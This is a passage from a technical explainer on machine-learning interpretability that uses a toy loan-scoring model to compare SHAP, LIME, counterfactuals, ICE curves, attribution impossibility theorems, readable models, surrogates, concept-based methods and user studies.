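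| Job only | 60 | +8.75 | −1.25 |
| Neither | 50 | −8.75 | +6.25 |

As with the counterfactual explanations of these scores, the same loan counts in favour of the applicant who has a job and against the one who doesn't, and neither explanation shows the rule. Someone with both explanations who also knew the formula and the mix of applicants could calculate the two missing scores. This soon becomes hopeless as features are added, because each yes/no feature adds only one number to a SHAP explanation but doubles the number of possible inputs.

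The main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee require attributions to have three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the attributions and the average output add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

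Among methods that explain an output as a sum of effects, only Shapley values have all three properties. This is a good reason to choose SHAP for dividing up a score. But none of the properties requires an attribution to match how the score would change if the applicant changed something. For the applicant with both features, SHAP attributes 1.25 points to the loan, but her score would drop by 10 points without it.

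The attribution also depends on who else applies. Suppose only a third of applicants have steady jobs, and half of those with jobs and half of those without have a loan. The model is unchanged and the applicant still scores 70, but the attribution to her loan is now 0. If only a fifth have steady jobs, it is −1. An applicant who reads these numbers as advice would think her loan makes no difference in the first case and lowers her score in the second, when paying it off would lower her score by 10 points in both.

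### Changing the input: counterfactuals and curves

Counterfactual explanations address such changes directly. In an example from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a lender tells somebody with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, a program looks for an input *x′* that stays close to the real input *x* but produces a target output *y′*. It minimises

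λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where the sum runs over the features *k*. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* usually varies in the data, so a change counts as small if the feature varies a lot. This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to read.

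The choice of distance affects the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When they measured distance by ordinary squared differences, the search found that this student would get an average prediction with a grade average of 8.4, although the other four students in the example had grade averages between 2.4 and 3.7. With the suggested distance, the search left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

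A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have been enough to alter the decision, but it may omit other factors that mattered. Suppose again that the bank approves scores of at least 55. The applicant with only a loan scores 30, and the smallest change that gets her approved is a steady job, which raises her score to 70. This explanation omits the loan, even though the loan lowers her score by 20 points. Wachter and colleagues warn auditors that a counterfactual that leaves someone's race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, although one that changes it does show that the decision depended on race. They suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

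Their definition also holds every other feature constant, but in real life changing one feature may change others. A new job may bring a different income, for example. With images, the search can also find a change that is too small for people to see but flips the classifier's answer. The resulting picture is very close to the original but may not resemble any real photograph in the features the model uses.

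Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves show a whole range of changes to one feature. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, take one case, replace the value of the chosen feature with each of its other observed values, and plot the model's outputs. For case *i*, the curve is

curveᵢ(s) = f(s, cᵢ),

where *s* is the value of the chosen feature and *cᵢ* stands for the case's other features, which keep their real values. In the loan model, the curve for the loan rises from 60 to 70 for an applicant with a job and falls from 50 to 30 for one without.

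A reader can use one curve to answer any what-if question about a single feature for a single person, at least over the values plotted. The curve doesn't show what happens when two features change at once, or whether other people's curves have the same shape. To compare shapes, a reader needs to see several curves together. If they are parallel, the chosen feature does not interact with the others.

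Goldstein and colleagues show how an average can conceal differences between individual cases. They simulated 1,000 cases in which raising one feature by a unit lowered the outcome by 5 in about half the cases and raised it by 5 in the rest. The average curve of the model they trained was nearly flat, which suggested that the feature had no effect, but the individual curves clearly rose or fell. A curve can also pass through combinations of features that are rare or absent in the data, so the model had little to learn from there.

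### What an attribution leaves open

Suppose a second bank uses a different model with the same two features.

| Applicant | First bank's score | Second bank's score |
|---|---|---|
| Job and loan | 70 | 70 |
| Job only | 60 | 75 |
| Loan only | 30 | 45 |
| Neither | 50 | 20 |

Both banks' models have an average score of 52.5 and give the applicant with a job and a loan 70. SHAP also gives her the same explanation at both banks: +16.25 for the job and +1.25 for the loan. But if she pays off the loan, her score falls by 10 at the first bank and rises by 5 at the second. So even a reader who understands SHAP perfectly can't tell from this explanation whether paying off the loan would raise or lower her score.

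Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which is a set of comparison cases or a single reference input. A method is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the reference input to the real one.

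Imagine a reader who wants to know which of two ways the output behaves when one feature changes slightly, such as whether it rises or falls with income. She sees the attribution and uses any rule she likes to decide, including one that involves chance. Let *a* be the probability of a correct answer that her rule guarantees for every model of the first kind, and *b* the probability it guarantees for every model of the second kind. The theorem states that

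a + b ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin to choose between two answers guarantees a 0.5 chance of being right, whichever answer is true. Always giving the first answer guarantees a chance of 1 when the first is true and 0 when the second is true. The two chances add up to 1 in both cases, and no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

The proof is easy to follow for a model with one feature. Suppose income alone determines the score, and an applicant with £30,000 scores 60. Completeness then requires the attribution to income to equal 60 minus the average score. If the average is 40, the attribution is +20, whether the score rises or falls around £30,000. Changing the model's scores only at incomes far from £30,000 can raise the average to 80, which makes the attribution −20, while the model stays the same near this applicant. For models with more features, Bilodeau and colleagues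 similarly construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen attribution.

The theorem assumes three conditions that make these constructions possible. The feature must vary continuously around the case, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that a similar proof works for features with more than a few separate values. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the reader. The class of possible models must be flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined at angles. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. The yes/no loan models do not meet these conditions, although the two banks show the same problem on a small scale.

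The theorem concerns guarantees over all possible models, including strange ones that no training procedure would produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They drew simple curves of the form axⁿ − x at random and proved that, under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve at the chosen point for between a quarter and a half of them. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and two methods based on the model's gradient, its rate of change at the input, did much better on some of the tables but no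 better than guessing on the images.

There are still several ways to learn about a model despite these results. If the model is linear, the tested attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. The theorem also assumes that the reader sees only the attribution, so knowing something else about the model may let her rule out other behaviours that fit the same attribution.

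The most general remedy is to run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in one feature. The task is to find out whether changes of up to δ have no effect or can move the output by at least ε. A test with *n* random trials never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a probability of 92 percent. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. A program can run that many, but a person exploring the model by hand can't. The loan applicant has one particular change in mind, so a single trial gives her the exact answer.

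### Why methods disagree about the same decision

Several methods have now put a number on the loan of the applicant who has both features.

| Method | Points for the loan | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | +10 | Her score with the loan minus her score without it |
| LIME with *w* = 0.1 | +7.3 | The loan's effect in a linear fit close to her |
| SHAP | +1.25 | The loan's share of the gap between her score and the average |
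| LIME with *w* = 1 | −5 | The loan's average effect over all four applicants |

All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things. LIME and SHAP are still closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights and no penalty on complexity. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and give different results.

Two versions of SHAP can also disagree. Most models need a value for every feature, so SHAP has to fill in values for the features it leaves out. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common ways to do this. The observational version averages over applicants who share the known features, while the interventional version treats the missing features as unrelated to the known ones. The two agree when features are independent, but having a job and having a loan may be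 correlated. Suppose that, of every 100 applicants, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only a job and 10 have only a loan. For the applicant with both, the observational version gives the loan +3.5 and the interventional version gives it −1. The observational version gives the loan some of the credit for the job because having a loan is evidence of having a job.

Whether such a result counts as a flaw depends on what people want attributions for. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no features.

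| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input in the top row, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. SHAP nevertheless gives feature 1 an attribution of 0 and feature 2 an attribution of 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues call this misleading because SHAP gives credit to a feature that cannot change the output on its own and isn't needed to guarantee it, and none to the feature that guarantees it. Feature 2 does raise the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 when feature 1 is unknown, and SHAP is supposed to count this. But few people who want to know why the output was 1 are likely to be asking about that effect.

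Their alternative keeps the Shapley formula but redefines v(S) as 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then gets all the credit. For the loan model's scores, the job and the loan each get half the credit for all four applicants, because both features are always needed to fix the exact score. If the output is only whether the score reaches 55, the job gets all the credit and the loan gets none. The method correctly identifies which features guarantee an output, but it no longer shows whether a feature raised or lowered the score, or by how much.

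Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from the two versions on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, where the two versions usually agreed on the top features, but 0.05 on one of the larger tables and 0 on handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is therefore too strong.

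The same method can also rank features differently after a bank retrains its model. If two features carry similar information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, equally accurate models may rely mainly on one or the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can then match each model, stay the same across retrained models and put every pair of features in order. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging attributions over at least 25 models made reversals rare, but it meant reporting some features as tied.

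Their rankings pool attributions over many cases, but the same logic applies to a single decision whenever equally good models base it on different factors. This matters a great deal to anyone who takes an explanation as evidence of how lending works, but less to a rejected applicant who wants to understand the model that rejected her, because that model is fixed.

An explanation that accurately describes a model can still mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which help a model although they have no statistical link to the outcome. For example, one thermometer's reading might depend on both a patient's fever and the temperature of the room, while a second thermometer measures only the room. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The room's temperature has nothing to do with who is ill, yet SHAP, LIME and counterfactual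 methods can all give it weight because the model uses it. A doctor who took the explanation to be about illness would wrongly conclude that the room's temperature is linked to it.

### The readers in the proofs

In Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, the reader is a rule that turns an attribution into an answer. Real readers can also draw on what Chen and colleagues call intuitions, such as the belief that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. But they make mistakes that this ideal reader doesn't, and interviews have recorded some of these misreadings.

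A proof can establish what follows from an explanation, but not what people will conclude from it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if it restricts how the model can behave in some way that the prediction alone does not. By this standard, faithfulness is too weak a requirement, because a tautology is perfectly faithful but adds nothing. The same is true of the gradient of a model whose output changes in steps, such as a decision tree, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere, however large the steps are.

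People may still learn nothing from an informative explanation. Somebody could recover the whole model from the SHAP explanations of two loan applicants, but only by doing the algebra. Most applicants presumably won't do this, and nobody can predict from a theorem how many would even notice that the number for the loan was positive in one explanation and negative in the other.

Létoffé and colleagues call attributions "misleading" when they don't match logical relevance. Their experiments compare the rankings of two programs, so they don't show how many people would take an attribution of 0 to mean that a feature played no part. Lundberg and Lee did use studies with people, to argue that SHAP agrees with human intuition better than some earlier methods. Those studies are evidence about which explanations seem natural, but they don't show whether people who read the explanations can predict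 what the model will do next.

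## What analysis shows about accounts of a whole model

Someone who wants to know how the loan model treats everyone could collect explanations of single decisions and work out the rule by algebra. Developers can spare people this work by providing an account of the whole model. They can train a model simple enough to read, fit a simple surrogate to a complex model, or summarise many local explanations. Reading the model itself gives an exact account, but the model's form has to stay simple. Surrogates and summaries work with any model but lose information about it.

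### Models that people can read directly

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, in which the first statement that fits a case decides it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives this list for predicting whether somebody will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
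- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from records in Florida. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules in the list.

With λ = 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them in advance. It found the best list for these records in under a minute.

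Scoring systems and small decision trees, which sort cases by a sequence of questions, are readable for the same reason. One of Rudin's example scoring systems has five yes/no items about age and past arrests, four worth one point and one worth minus one. A total of 1 means a 50 percent risk of arrest within three years of release, and a total of 4 means 95.3 percent.

An additive model has one curve for each feature. It reads a value off each curve and adds the values up:

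g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here β₀ is a constant, each curve *f* can have any shape, and *g* is a fixed conversion, for example from a probability to the logarithm of the odds. If every curve is a straight line, the result is a linear model.

Separate curves can't express an effect that depends on another feature. The loan surrogate, 42.5 + 25 × job − 5 × loan, gets every applicant's score wrong for this reason. Developers can fix this by adding terms for pairs of features, which they display as heat maps. They usually shift each term so that it averages zero over the training data. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the loan model then looks like this:

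| Term | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5 |
| Job | +12.5 with a job, −12.5 without |
| Loan | −2.5 with a loan, +2.5 without |
| Job and loan together | +7.5 with both or neither, −7.5 with only one |

This account is complete and exact, but a person who looks only at the loan's own term will conclude that loans slightly lower scores. To see that a loan raises the scores of people with jobs, she has to add the last two rows.

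### The pneumonia model and its rule about asthma

The best-known case for reading the whole model comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a system that learned explicit rules from the same kind of data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

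Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain where this rule came from. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that these patients died less often than others. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients whose lower risk depended on that care.

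The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, even though it was less accurate.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on 4,352 others. The model had 46 curves, one for each feature, and 10 heat maps for pairs of features. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The additive model scored 0.858, logistic regression 0.843, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, 0.846.

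The asthma pattern appeared again, as a separate term in the model. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network from the 1990s had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rule-learning system had produced no rule about it. The curve for heart rate revealed a different problem. The records listed a heart rate of 0 for 91 percent of patients, which meant that the rate was either normal or not measured.

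Ordinary accuracy tests couldn't have exposed the asthma rule. The patients in the test set had received the same intensive care, so the rule made predictions about them more accurate.

Explanations of single predictions could easily have missed it as well. The effect of having asthma shows up most clearly in the explanation for a patient who has it. If 5 percent of patients have some condition, a doctor who reads ten explanations at random has a 60 percent chance of seeing none of those patients. Even if she sees a patient with asthma, it is one feature among 46, and because it lowers the predicted risk, an explanation that lists the main reasons for a high risk would leave it out. If she noticed it, she still couldn't tell from one patient whether the model treats everyone with asthma this way.

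A doctor who already suspected the rule could have found it by running the model on the same patient with and without asthma. The whole-model view let readers find it without suspecting it first. But the curve shows only what the model does with asthma. As Chen and colleagues' theorems would suggest, readers also had to know that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia to see a problem with the rule.

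Caruana and colleagues could repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it. Because each term averages zero, deleting one doesn't introduce a general bias into the predictions. Deleting the asthma term may still leave part of the pattern in the model. For example, many people with asthma wheeze, so the separate term for wheezing may have absorbed some of the effect of their intensive care.

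Caruana and colleagues' second model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and was about as accurate as the best alternative they tested. But it used 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check all the curves. They instead presented three patients, with the six terms that added most to each one's risk. These explanations are more trustworthy than LIME's because they show terms that the model actually adds up. However, they are local explanations, and a list of the terms that add most to a patient's risk is unlikely to reveal another problem like the asthma rule.

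### Surrogates and the measure of fidelity

When a model is too complex to read, people can read a simpler surrogate. Fossemò and colleagues, for instance, trained neural networks on people's preferences among recipes and then approximated the networks with logical rules. They only needed to query the networks, so the method also works for someone who can't see the training data. The time to learn the rules grew exponentially with the amount of data, so they had to compress the features first.

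Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate imitates its model. For decisions, it is the share of tested inputs on which the two agree. For scores, a common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − s(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²,

where *f* is the model, *s* is the surrogate and f̄ is the model's average score. A perfect imitation has an R² of 1, and a surrogate that always gives the average score has an R² of 0.

The loan surrogate's R² is 0.74, but its fidelity on decisions depends on the pass mark. Fidelity is 100 percent at the earlier pass mark of 55. If the bank raises the pass mark to 65, the model approves only applicants with a job and a loan, while the surrogate approves only those with a job and no loan. Fidelity falls to 50 percent, although neither formula has changed.

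Fidelity also depends on which people are in the test data. Rudin argues that people can't trust a surrogate that agrees with its model 90 percent of the time, because they don't know which tenth of the explanations are wrong. That standard is too strict for someone who wants a rough forecast of many decisions, but the problem is serious for someone who wants to know about a particular group. If the group makes up a tenth of applicants, a surrogate can be wrong about every member and still have 90 percent fidelity.

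Even perfect fidelity would not show that the surrogate uses the same features as the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend non-linearly on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A linear surrogate can't reproduce that dependence, so it could use race to compensate, even if COMPAS never used race directly.

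Rudin therefore proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name fits what the fidelity score measures. A summary that includes race can still be important evidence that a tool scores people of different races differently, but it can't show which of the tool's features produced the difference.

### What averages of local explanations hide

The third way to describe a whole model is to explain many single decisions and combine the results. With SHAP, analysts often average the absolute values of each feature's attributions, because positive and negative attributions would otherwise tend to cancel out. In the loan model, where all four applicants are equally common, the signed average is zero for both features.

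The attributions to job status are +16.25, −16.25, +8.75 and −8.75, so their average size is 12.5. For loan status they are +1.25, −6.25, −1.25 and +6.25, with an average size of 3.75. A bar chart of these two averages would show that job status matters more than three times as much as loan status, but not whether loans help or hurt, or that this depends on job status.

Many different models can produce the same chart. Suppose two other banks use these formulas:

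- **Bank B:** score = 36.25 + 25 × job + 7.5 × loan
- **Bank C:** score = 43.75 + 25 × job − 7.5 × loan

| Applicant | Original bank | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and loan | 70 | 68.75 | 61.25 |
| Job only | 60 | 61.25 | 68.75 |
| Loan only | 30 | 43.75 | 36.25 |
| Neither | 50 | 36.25 | 43.75 |
| Average size of attribution to job | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Average size of attribution to loan | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

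A loan always helps at Bank B, always hurts at Bank C, and can help or hurt at the original bank. The summary is the same for all three, so nobody could use it to advise an applicant about a loan.

Analysts can recover much of this information by plotting all the attributions instead of averaging them. At Bank B, all applicants with loans would have a loan attribution of +3.75, and at Bank C they would all have −3.75. At the original bank, some would have +1.25 and others −6.25. Colouring each point by job status would also make the reversal easy to see. With hundreds of features, though, the analyst has to guess which one to colour by.

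*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a mismatch that can arise when engineers give such rankings to decision-makers. The engineers believe a ranked list of influential features makes the model transparent, but the decision-makers want to know why one feature outranks another and how the prediction would change if they took some feasible action. The example of the three banks shows that the list may not contain the answer to the second question, however well the engineers explain it.

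### Concepts as a link between one case and a class

Averaging is even less useful for images. A pixel in the top left corner may show a zebra's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so its average importance means almost nothing. Researchers can instead explain classifications through concepts that people recognise, such as stripes.

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, is a well-known method of this kind. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. A user collects, for example, striped pictures and random pictures for comparison. The program feeds both sets to the network and records the activations in one layer, the numbers that the layer computes for each picture. It then finds a boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector **v** is perpendicular to this boundary and points from "not striped" towards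 "striped".

For a photograph with activations **a**, the network's sensitivity to the concept is

sensitivity = ∇h(**a**) · **v**,

where *h* is the network's output for the class "zebra" and ∇h shows how that output responds to small changes in the activations. A positive value means that adding a little more "stripedness" would raise the output. The TCAV score for the class is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

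Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV scores can make an irrelevant concept look important. They trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, but colour had nothing to do with the right answer, and the network classified every test image correctly. The TCAV score for colour was still significant in two of the network's three layers.

The network had recorded the colour of the bars without relying on it to classify them, so its output was slightly sensitive to the colour direction. TCAV counts only the sign of the sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores 1, the same as a concept that determines the answer. Schrouff and colleagues repeated the procedure with resampled concept pictures and found that the scores of irrelevant concepts could flip between 0 and 1.

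Their repair, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), measures how much the concept contributes to the output. It starts from a baseline that represents missing information, such as a black image, and adds up the effect of the concept along the path from the baseline's activations to the real ones. In one version, the baseline is the same image with some amount λ of the concept removed, and the score simplifies to

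ICS = h(**a**) − h(**a** − λ**v**).

This resembles a counterfactual explanation that changes a concept inside the network instead of a feature of the input. The score explains one image, and its average over many images describes a class, so people can compare the two directly. The orientation scores were close to +50 percent for vertical bars and −50 percent for horizontal ones, and the colour scores were near zero.

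ICS also gave more detailed results than TCAV on photographs. In the "basketball" class, TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey the top score of 1. It also gave high scores to perceived gender (0.85) and race (0.91). ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of meaningless directions. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this does not prove the network is unbiased. Across three zebra photographs, stripes mattered more and resemblance to a horse mattered less the closer the animal was to the camera.

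A class average of ICS, like any average, can hide a reversal. Schrouff and colleagues reduce this risk by plotting every image's score.

The results also depend on which concepts people think to test and how many pictures they collect. On the bars, cutting the number of concept pictures from 30 to 0.1 per dimension of the layer reduced the contrast between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45 to 15 percent. When people in one study tried to predict a network's answers, some wondered whether the chosen concepts covered everything that mattered. This doubt doesn't arise with an additive model, because its terms are the whole model.

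### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that people should use directly readable models for high-stakes decisions because surrogates and other after-the-fact explanations have faults. This argument would be weak if readable models were much less accurate, but Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for data whose features already mean something to people, such as age or number of arrests.

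COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the CORELS list uses only age, sex and prior offences, yet the two had similar rates of correct and false predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. Using so many factors also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would see it immediately if they could read the model.

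Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, accuracy varied by at most 1 percent between algorithms on the same fixed data. Engineers who could read the models found errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect that simple, accurate models exist. For many datasets, a large number of different models are about equally accurate, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that random noise in the outcomes produces this effect. Two loan applicants with identical records may differ in whether they repay, and a complex model that fits such random differences will do badly on new applicants. Developers therefore have to use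 simpler models, and many of these perform about equally well. If the set of good models is large, and simple functions can closely approximate complex ones, the set is likely to contain a simple model.

The argument shows that a good simple model probably exists under these conditions, but finding it can take a lot of computation. It also doesn't apply when the input determines the answer, as when a model has to identify a chair in a photograph. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language.

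### Accuracy, size and unreadable inputs

Recent benchmarks make it harder to call the trade-off a myth, even for tables of data. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark on which developers compare methods across many datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) reports results for 99 methods on its 51 datasets in November 2026, including these:

| Method | Kind of model | Elo rating | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
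| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model for tables | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Large collection of decision trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Additive model with pairs | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | Average of many decision trees | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

A foundation model for tables is a neural network that has learned from many other tables, so it can make predictions about a new one without a separate training run. Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another. On the usual Elo scale, the additive model would beat LightGBM on about 29 percent of tasks and Kumo-Tabular on about 2 percent. The last column shows how much results would improve if each method were replaced by the best model for each dataset.

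The additive model outperformed the random forest, which nobody can read as a whole, so complexity alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. The additive model was also fairly close to LightGBM in possible gain. The foundation models are the bigger challenge to Rudin's position, because their lead is large and most of them are recent.

These averages don't refute the theory, since the benchmark mixes noisy problems with others that are almost free of noise. Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026) point out in *TabPFN-3.5* that the best models solve two of the datasets almost perfectly, which makes tiny differences in error look large. But Rudin also made the broad practical claim that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on a multitude of noisy problems. Applying that claim to a specific problem now requires evidence from that problem.

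Using a readable model can reduce accuracy, and the size of the loss depends on the data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together, but they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Readable models also differ greatly in performance. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, additive models and learned formulas did best and linear models did worst. For choosing between two classes, most methods performed about equally well. Billa and colleagues didn't test any black boxes, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model instead.

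For a bank or hospital, it is sensible to train both kinds of model and measure the difference in accuracy. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A stricter proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The reporting rule is easier to defend now that the accuracy gap is sometimes large, because it lets people weigh a known loss of accuracy against the chance of finding another flaw like the asthma rule.

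A model can also have a readable form but be too large to read in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps in many additive models are so irregular that experts can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every heat map to a single smooth hill or dip. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and approached the accuracy of those with pairs. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that equally accurate additive models can have different curves. A person who reads one of them therefore learns how that model works, but not necessarily how the world works.

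The final objection concerns inputs that mean little on their own, such as pixels or fragments of words. A short rule about the brightness of three pixels would be easy to read but useless. One response is to make the model work through concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion adjustable numbers. They trained it with more than 33,000 labelled concepts and made its output an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from a remainder that the labels don't cover.

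Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow as the models got larger. This is good evidence that developers can make a language model partly readable with a moderate penalty. People can see which concepts contributed to a particular answer, but 33,000 concepts are too many to read through, as are the hospital model's 4,000 terms, and the remainder has no labels.

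## Experiments comparing local explanations, global explanations and both

A simple experiment could test whether people understand a model better with both a local explanation and a global account than with either one alone. Researchers would give one group neither, a second group local explanations, a third a global account and a fourth both, then test everyone on new cases. Between 2021 and 2023, four research teams ran similar experiments, but each left out at least one of these groups.

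### Adding a local explanation to a global one

In 2021, Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to look at 40 pictures each and predict whether an image classifier would label them as zebras. Many pictures were borderline cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. Everyone saw examples from the training data, figures on the classifier's accuracy and three sample predictions. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw how much each of six concepts, such as stripes, influenced the zebra class on average. A third group saw these averages along with each concept's influence on the classification of the picture they were judging.

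| Explanations | People | All 40 pictures | Pictures the classifier got right | Pictures the classifier got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% | 66% | 68% |
| Global | 28 | 65% | 66% | 68% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% | 84% | 74% |

The last two columns leave out ten pictures on which the participants disagreed about the animal. Adding local explanations to the global account raised overall accuracy by 17 points, and this gain remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The group given only the global account scored 4 points lower than the group without explanations, though this difference would not be significant after the same correction.

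The task favoured local explanations, as Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge. The local scores measured how much each concept had contributed to the answer "zebra" for the picture people were judging. If every score was near zero, the classifier had probably given another answer. People could therefore have guessed many of the classifier's answers from the scores without learning how it would treat a different picture. Hase and Bansal avoid this problem by testing people on new cases.

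The experiment had no local-only group, so it also can't show how much the global averages contributed to the gain. Some participants reported using both explanations, giving more weight to a picture's score for a concept if that concept mattered more to the class as a whole. But on the 11 pictures the classifier got wrong, having both explanations raised accuracy by only 6 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence for combining them is weakest for knowing where a model fails, which is part of deep understanding.

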